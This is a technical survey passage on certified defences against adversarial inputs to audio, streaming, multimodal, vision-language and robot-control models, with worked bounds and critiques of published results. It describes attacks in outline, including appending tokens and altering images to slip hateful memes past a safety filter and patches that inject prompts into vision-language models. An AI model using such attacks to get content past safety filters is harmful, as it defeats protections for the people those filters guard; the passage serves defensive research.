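### Gaussian smoothing of whole recordings

Most published certificates use randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise, so they cover changes up to a certain ℓ2 size, measured over the whole recording. *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added a cleaning step called AudioPure. A diffusion model trained to turn noise into speech removes the noise from each noisy copy of a recording before an ordinary classifier labels it. The paper used 100,000 copies per recording. The table gives certified accuracy on spoken digits with noise of σ = 0.5.

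| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 30% | 21% | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| Classifier trained with noise | 49% | 39% | 33% | 14% | 3% |
| AudioPure | 45% | 40% | 35% | 21% | 13% |

The undefended classifier labelled every clean recording in the test correctly, so the noise removes more than half of the accuracy even without an attack. AudioPure also kept 84% accuracy under an attack of ℓ2 size 0.253, but that version added far less noise, so the 84% and the 40% in the table are results for different defences. All of these radii are far smaller than the change a local replacement can make. If samples run from −1 to 1, an attacker who overwrites 0.1 seconds can make a change of ℓ2 size 80.

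Speech recognition is harder to smooth because noisy copies of a recording rarely produce the same sentence. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcriptions. They therefore used a tool called ROVER to align the transcriptions of 16 copies and vote on each word.

The guarantee reduces transcription to a yes-or-no question, whether the output is within a word error rate (the share of words that are wrong) of k from a chosen sentence s. If a noisy transcription meets this limit with probability at least p, where p is more than 1/2, it still meets it more than half the time after any change to the audio of ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p). This bound is about 0.026 for σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9. The proof covers a single noisy transcription, not the result of the word-by-word vote.

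Olivier and Raj measured robustness under attack but computed no certificates, because each would need tens of thousands of runs of a large recogniser. An attacker could make the undefended system output a chosen sentence by adding noise 27 decibels quieter than the speech. With σ = 0.02 and a recogniser trained on noisy speech, the attacker had to raise the noise to 8 decibels below the speech, which is plainly audible. The word error rate without an attack rose from 8% to 14%.

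### Certifying who is speaking

A speaker recogniser turns a recording into an embedding that represents the voice, and finds the enrolled speaker with the nearest average embedding. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, smoothed the embedding itself by averaging it over noisy copies. Let g(x) be the result, c₁ the nearest speaker's average embedding and c₂ the second nearest, both scaled to length 1. They define

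φ = 1/2 + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. Each noisy copy contributes a number between 0 and 1 to this average, so φ plays the part of a share of the vote, and the claimed certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(φ).

The radius is small even in a favourable case. If the smoothed embedding equals c₁ and the two speakers' embeddings are at right angles, φ is 0.854 and the radius is 1.05σ. At the default noise level of σ = 0.01, the radius is about 0.01 for a three-second recording.

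The theorem also uses only the second-nearest speaker, which is not always enough. Suppose g(x) has inner products of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.39 with speakers A, B and C. A and B sound alike, with embeddings 0.45 apart, while A and C are 1.73 apart. B is the second nearest, and φ for B gives a radius of 0.28σ. But g(x) is closer to the boundary between A and C than to the boundary between A and B, and φ for C gives a radius of only 0.08σ. One can construct a network in which C becomes nearer than A after a change of 0.18σ, which is within the certified radius. Using the smallest φ over all other enrolled speakers fixes the certificate.

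The default settings allow too much statistical error as well. The paper gives the failure probability as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), where K is the number of enrolled speakers and α is the error allowed in each estimate. With α = 0.001 and K = 1,118, this comes to 67%. Lowering α to one in a million would reduce the failure probability to about 0.1%, and should reduce certified accuracy only slightly, since Korzh and colleagues found that α hardly affected it.

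The tests used two recognisers and recordings of 118 speakers. The more accurate recogniser had 95.0% accuracy without smoothing, and certifying a recording with it took about 120 seconds. Ordinary smoothing over class probabilities gave larger radii, but an embedding model does not supply those probabilities. The guarantee covers small additions to one particular recording, but not a new recording of the same person or a cloned voice.

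### What an audio radius refers to

In June 2026, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues showed in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* that a certified radius for audio means little unless one knows which values received the noise. Smoothing certifies changes to those values, which may be waveform samples or spectrogram entries, and a radius for one does not translate into a radius for the other.

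On ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, adding noise to the spectrogram certified 68.42% of clips at some radius above zero, and adding the same level of noise to the waveform certified 65.53%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the spectrogram certificate covers changes to the spectrogram and gives no radius for changes to the sound.

The scale of the signal also matters, because doubling the volume makes a fixed radius half as large relative to the sound. Park and colleagues therefore also express the radius in decibels below the signal. At σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.008 for both spoken commands and environmental sounds, but this was 84 decibels below the commands and 91 below the environmental sounds. According to the published figures, both sets of clips had the same average loudness, but the environmental ones were five times as long. That is enough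 to explain the whole 7-decibel gap without any difference between kinds of sound.

The median radii are identical because both are at the upper limit, which is about 3.2σ with 10,000 noisy copies and an allowed error of 0.001. They therefore depend on the number of copies and the noise level, and more noise could have allowed certification against larger changes. At σ = 0.02, the median radius for spoken commands rose to 0.064 while the certified share stayed at about 92%.

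Processing after the noise is added can also change which classifier the certificate describes. If the noisy waveform is clipped, the certificate holds for a system that always clips its input, but not for the same network without clipping. When the team clipped noisy waveforms to the range from −1 to 1, the certified share fell from 92.25% to 80.05% for spoken commands and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental sounds. The drop was this large partly because the recordings had an RMS of about 1, so clipping removed much of the sound itself.

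Park and colleagues recommend that every audio certificate state which numbers it covers, where the change enters, how the system sets the gain, the radius both raw and relative to the signal, and any processing after the noise. The gain needs particular care because in their main experiments it comes from the clean clip and stays fixed, whereas a deployed system may have to compute it from a clip that an attacker has already altered.

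Certificates for localised changes would need similar details. If the columns of a spectrogram start 10 ms apart, a certificate for ten altered columns does not cover 0.1 seconds of altered sound, which can touch 13 columns.

### Continuous streams

Some systems listen continuously and make a new prediction at every moment. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) certifies the average accuracy over a whole stream instead of each prediction. A stream is a sequence of items, such as short pieces of sound, and the model bases each prediction on the last w items. The attacker may change some items a lot and others not at all, as long as the average ℓ2 change per item is at most ε. The defence adds Gaussian noise to the input and needs only one noisy copy per prediction.

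The theorem limits the loss of expected accuracy to wψ(ε), where ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2σ)) and erf is the Gauss error function. ψ(d) is the largest amount by which the noise can change the probability of any outcome between two items that are a distance d apart. The proof has three steps:

- Replace the items in a window one at a time. Changing item i by dᵢ lowers the expected accuracy of that prediction by at most ψ(dᵢ).
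- Each item appears in at most w windows, so the average loss over the stream is at most w times the average of ψ(dᵢ).
- The curve ψ flattens as d grows, so the average of ψ(dᵢ) is at most ψ of the average change, which is at most ψ(ε).

With w = 2, σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 20 percentage points, however long the stream is. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on spoken digits joined together with background noise, using windows of two items of 4,000 values each. Smaller windows gave stronger certificates, as the formula implies.

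When an attacker replaces a few items with arbitrary content, counting the predictions that could change gives a better bound than the theorem and needs no noise. An attacker who overwrites r items can affect at most wr predictions. If one item in 1,000 changes and w is 2, accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. For the same attack at σ = 0.4, the theorem allows a loss of 12.6 points, because overwriting an item's 4,000 values, each between 0 and 1, can produce a change with an ℓ2 norm of 63. Neither bound protects any particular prediction, so an attacker may still be able to alter a critical command.

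### Testing every possible change

If a threat model permits few enough changes, a computer can test them all. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, did this for a network that receives speech as pulse counts in 140 channels, in time steps of 5 ms. The permitted change moves one count to the step before or after it in the same channel. Dikmen tested all 725,070 such changes to 100 recordings. The network labelled 84 recordings correctly, but at least one change made it mislabel 13 of those, so its robust accuracy on this sample is exactly 71%.

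Average accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it rose from 84.00% to 84.54% under a randomly chosen change, as some changes corrected mistakes. Five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful changes. A gradient-guided search found all 13 vulnerable recordings only after trying 73% of the candidates. Testing every change is not feasible for arbitrary content, because a single 5 ms step would have about 10⁴² possible contents even if each channel could hold only a zero or a one.

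Dikmen also found that a recording's label could depend on the other recordings in its batch, the group that the network processes together. Reordering the recordings changed 531 labels in a set of 9,981 recordings, and a software correction fixed this by keeping the recordings separate. Without such a correction, a vote over fragments could lose its guarantee, because altering one fragment might change the labels of untouched fragments in the same batch.

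## Inputs that combine several modalities, 2024-2026

Some models take several kinds of input, or modalities, at once. A content filter may classify a picture together with its caption, and a car may combine a camera image with depth measurements. Separate certificates for the picture and the caption do not protect the filter against changes to both, because each certificate holds only if the other input stays the same.

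### Why separate certificates do not add up

Suppose a filter gives a post's picture and caption 8 points each and blocks any post with a total of 10 or more. The permitted changes to either one can lower its score to as low as 3. Changing only one leaves a total of at least 11, so the post is still blocked and both certificates are valid. An attacker who changes both can lower the total to 6 and get the post through.

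The same problem arises within a single modality. *RNN-Guard* (2023) proves that robustness to a change in one frame of a sequence does not imply robustness when every frame may change.

The label may also depend on how the inputs combine. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the example of a hateful meme with the caption "Look how many people love you". A safety filter classified the picture and the caption as safe on their own but the pair as unsafe. Certificates for the separate inputs would guarantee only the two "safe" labels, not the "unsafe" label for the pair.

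### Keeping a random part of each modality

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced *MMCert*, which they describe as the first certified defence for multimodal models. It makes many copies of the input, keeps a random selection of elements (such as pixels, video frames or pieces of sound) from each modality in each copy, and takes a vote among the model's predictions.

Suppose modality i has nᵢ elements, each copy keeps kᵢ of them, and the attacker changes rᵢ. With C(a, b) as the number of ways to choose b items from a, the share of copies that contain no changed element is

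q = ∏ᵢ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ).

As with randomly masked text, the attack can change only the other copies, so a lead of more than a fraction 2(1 − q) of the votes is enough.

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, which contains recordings of actors speaking with different emotions. Each copy kept 5 of a clip's 108 video frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio elements. If the attacker changes eight elements in each modality, 67.5% of copies avoid the changed video frames, 90.4% avoid the changed audio, and 61.0% avoid both. The other 39.0% could all switch from the top class to the runner-up, so the top class needs a lead of 78 percentage points.

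MMCert certified more than 40% of the test clips against this attack, while the baseline, randomised ablation, certified none. Levine and Feizi developed randomised ablation for single images, and here it drew one random selection from the pooled elements of both modalities.

The baseline's certified accuracy of 0% is weak evidence about how well it classifies, because with only 100 copies per clip it could not have certified any clip. It kept 3,000 of the 79,488 pooled elements, so certifying a clip against 16 changes requires a lead of at least 92 points. At the confidence level used, even a unanimous vote proves only that the top class has a share of at least 91.5%. MMCert reaches the same limit at ten changes in each modality, which require a lead of 93 points, and its certified accuracy there is also 0%. More copies would raise the limit for both methods.

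The audio guarantee is also much smaller than it appears. Each audio element is a single sound sample, and a 3.6-second clip has 79,380 of them, or 22,050 per second. Eight samples last about a third of a millisecond, whereas eight video frames last about a quarter of a second.

MMCert also has rules for added and deleted elements. It certified more than 40% of clips against ten additions in each modality, and more than 60% against ten deletions. These rules require the base model to ignore the original positions of the elements it receives. If the defence instead blanks the missing elements in place, an inserted frame shifts all later frames and the copies no longer match.

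### Road images and contiguous changes

The second test used KITTI Road, in which a model uses a colour image and a depth image to label each pixel of a street scene as road or not road. MMCert did better than randomised ablation for every tested combination of changes. Each image has 465,750 pixels, and MMCert kept 9,000 from the colour image and 1,000 from the depth image.

These settings limit the certificate to very small changes. A lead can't exceed 100 points, so q must be at least one half, which allows at most 31 changed pixels in each image. A 5 × 5 patch on both images is within this limit, but a 6 × 6 patch is not. The baseline's limit is almost the same, at 32 pixels in each image. MMCert does better than the baseline when the attacker changes more depth pixels than colour pixels, because its copies contain few depth pixels. If the attacker changes four times as many depth pixels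 as colour pixels, MMCert's limit is 24 colour and 96 depth pixels, compared with 12 and 48 for the baseline. The experiment used only 100 copies, which lowered the limits further.

MMCert counts changed elements regardless of their position, so its guarantee is no stronger when they form one block. A vote over short stretches of a recording would take advantage of the changes being adjacent. Suppose each copy of a RAVDESS clip shows five consecutive video frames with their sound, with one copy starting at each frame and wrapping around at the end of the clip. An attacker who overwrites eight consecutive video frames affects 12 of the 108 copies, and overwriting an equally long stretch of sound elsewhere affects at most 13 more. A lead of more than 50 votes, or 46 percentage points, is then enough to certify the prediction, even though the attacker has replaced a quarter of a second of sound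 instead of eight samples. This example is a calculation without test results, and a base classifier might do worse on such short stretches than on frames spread over the whole clip.

### Changed words together with a small image change

Delattre and colleagues certify a filter against an attacker who changes up to d text tokens and also alters the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. Their hybrid randomised smoothing makes many copies of the input, corrupting random tokens and adding Gaussian noise to the image in each. The certificate is a lower bound on the share of copies that the filter would still label "unsafe" after the attack.

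For example, suppose the defence masks each token with probability 0.5, and the filter labels 95% of the copies "unsafe". The attacker changes one token and perturbs the image by half the noise level (ε = 0.5σ).

- The changed token is visible in half of the copies. In the worst case, all of these were "unsafe" before the attack and are "safe" after it.
- The other half must supply the remaining 45 points of the original 95, so 90% of them were "unsafe".
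- The image change can lower that 90% to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 0.5), or 78%. This leaves 39% of all copies "unsafe".

At least 45% of copies would still be "unsafe" after the text change alone, and at least 87% after the image change alone. If the filter blocks a post when more than 40% of copies are "unsafe", the block is certified against either change alone but not against both together.

The general method ranks all possible noisy copies by γ, the probability of a copy after the attack divided by its probability before. Text and image noise are independent, so γ is the text ratio times the image ratio. As with AdaptDel for text, in the worst case the "unsafe" copies are those with the lowest γ. The verifier finds the cut-off in γ below which the copies' total probability before the attack equals the known value, then adds up the probabilities of those copies after the attack.

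With text alone, many copies share the same ratio, and the cut-off may fall within such a group. Gaussian noise spreads the ratios continuously, so there is exactly one cut-off, which a simple numerical search finds. The verifier doesn't have to try actual words, because with the noise used here only the number of changed tokens matters. The worst image change always uses the full distance ε.

### Results for a text-and-image safety filter

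Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for images and text. They selected 400 pairs from the Hateful Memes dataset in which the picture and the text were safe separately but unsafe together. The main attack appends tokens to the text, and the defence replaces each token in the suffix region with a random one with probability 0.25. These are averages for 100 pairs that at least one of the methods could certify:

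| Certificate | Image radius (ℓ2) | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76, with one appended token | 3.07 |

Joint protection therefore has little downside in this setting. Certified accuracy was 38% with three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, and almost zero with five or more tokens. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text alone.

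The results depend on a filter that reports "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of the copies are unsafe. Random replacement removes all three appended tokens in only 1.6% of copies, so a majority vote could not certify these suffixes. The low threshold makes the certificate possible but may cause the filter to block many safe pairs. The certified results do not measure how often this happens because they cover only unsafe pairs.

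The threshold also affects a comparison with MMCert. Delattre and colleagues report that keeping a random half of the tokens and image patches left none of 100 pairs above the certification threshold, although on average 12% of the copies were unsafe. These results can't both be true at a threshold of 0.0046%, so the comparison must have used a much higher one. For a pair with 12% unsafe copies, at least an eighth of the copies would still avoid three appended tokens, so at least 1.5% of all copies would be unsafe. That is enough to certify the pair at the hybrid method's own threshold if the image is unchanged. Their broader point is still reasonable, since random selection often removes a word or detail that makes the pair unsafe.

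The image guarantee is also far too small to cover a sticker. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 3.76 covers arbitrary content only in a patch of 2 × 2 pixels. Certification took about 500 seconds per pair on an H100 GPU.

Existing methods for localised changes could in principle defend against a larger image patch and a text suffix together. The filter would check every combination of a masked image and a shortened text, as erase-and-check does for text alone. With 36 masks and 0 to 20 tokens removed from the end of the text, this takes 36 × 21 = 756 checks. One of these checks hides the patch and removes exactly the suffix, which leaves the original text and a masked copy of the original image. If the filter flags the original text with every masked copy, no such attack can get through. This method is also derived and untested, and each of the 756 checks could raise a false alarm.

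### Patches on vision-language models

No published certificate appears to cover a vision-language model's free-text answers against a patch with arbitrary content. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024) proposes SmoothVLM, which masks random pixels in several copies of an image and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that the patch usually stops working once a certain share of pixels is masked. An attacker may be able to make a patch that keeps working, so the guarantee does not cover every patch. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses Gaussian smoothing, which gives a guarantee only for changes of limited total size. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certifying a complete multimodal model, including its generated text, as still challenging.

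*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts double masking to certify robot control against adversarial patches. It applies to vision-language-action models, which receive camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, and output a short series of movements. Because movements are continuous numbers, two masked copies rarely give exactly the same output, so CertVLA checks whether the outputs are close enough.

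CertVLA first measures how much adding mask j to mask i changes the predicted movement on runs without an attack, and sets Qᵢⱼ to the 95th percentile of these changes. It then uses other attack-free runs to choose a multiplier τ. At each decision, it looks for a mask i for which adding any second mask j changes the predicted movement by at most τQᵢⱼ, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The robot executes the movement predicted with mask i alone.

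One of the second masks hides the patch, so with that mask added, the model predicts the same movement as it would without an attack. The executed movement is within τQᵢⱼ of that prediction. For example, if Qᵢⱼ is 0.02 and τ is 1.5, the two differ by at most 0.03 on CertVLA's scale. A run is certified if every decision passes.

The certificate covers the robot's movements but does not guarantee that it completes its task. The masks may hide the object that the robot should pick up, or small differences in movement may add up to a missed grasp. Lu and colleagues prove that a certified run succeeds, but only by assuming that movements this close to the masked predictions always complete the task.

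The experiments cover four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. In the table, certified success means the robot completed the task and every decision passed.

| Model | Success, patch attack | Certified success, patch | Success, texture attack | Certified success, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with two masks | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
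| π₀ | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

On a real robot arm, π₀.₅ completed nine of ten trials without an attack and four with a patch in view. With CertVLA it completed six, and three of those had a certificate.

These percentages are not comparable with certified accuracy on clean images, because Lu and colleagues counted certificates on runs under particular attacks. The certificate for each successful run holds against any patch within the size limit, but another patch might make more decisions fail the check, so the 94% is not a lower bound on performance under every attack.

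The choice of τ guarantees only that at least half of new clean runs will pass. A larger τ would let more pass but allow larger differences in movement. Computation may also be a problem for a moving robot. With an 8 × 8 grid of masks, one of the paper's settings, a decision takes at least 66 predictions and can take 4,161.

With a second camera, the patch may appear at different places in the two images, so some combination of masks has to hide it in both at once. A set of masks that covers every position in one image does not guarantee this if each mask has the same position in both images.

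### Video

MMCert's certificate for eight changed frames covers replacing a quarter of a second of video, but not a localised change that stays in view throughout, such as a small sticker, because the sticker changes all 108 frames.

Early guarantees for video networks addressed changes other than localised ones. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) measures how much the optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, can change while the label is guaranteed to stay the same. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* validates large video networks against geometric changes.

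*Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) certifies networks against changes to a subset of video frames or to patches within consecutive frames. The verifier computes the effect of the change on the first convolutional layer exactly, then passes approximate bounds through the later layers. The exact step uses the fact that most of the video is unchanged, which a norm limit over every frame does not take into account. In tests on human actions, driving and medical scans, limiting the attacker in this way allowed tighter bounds.
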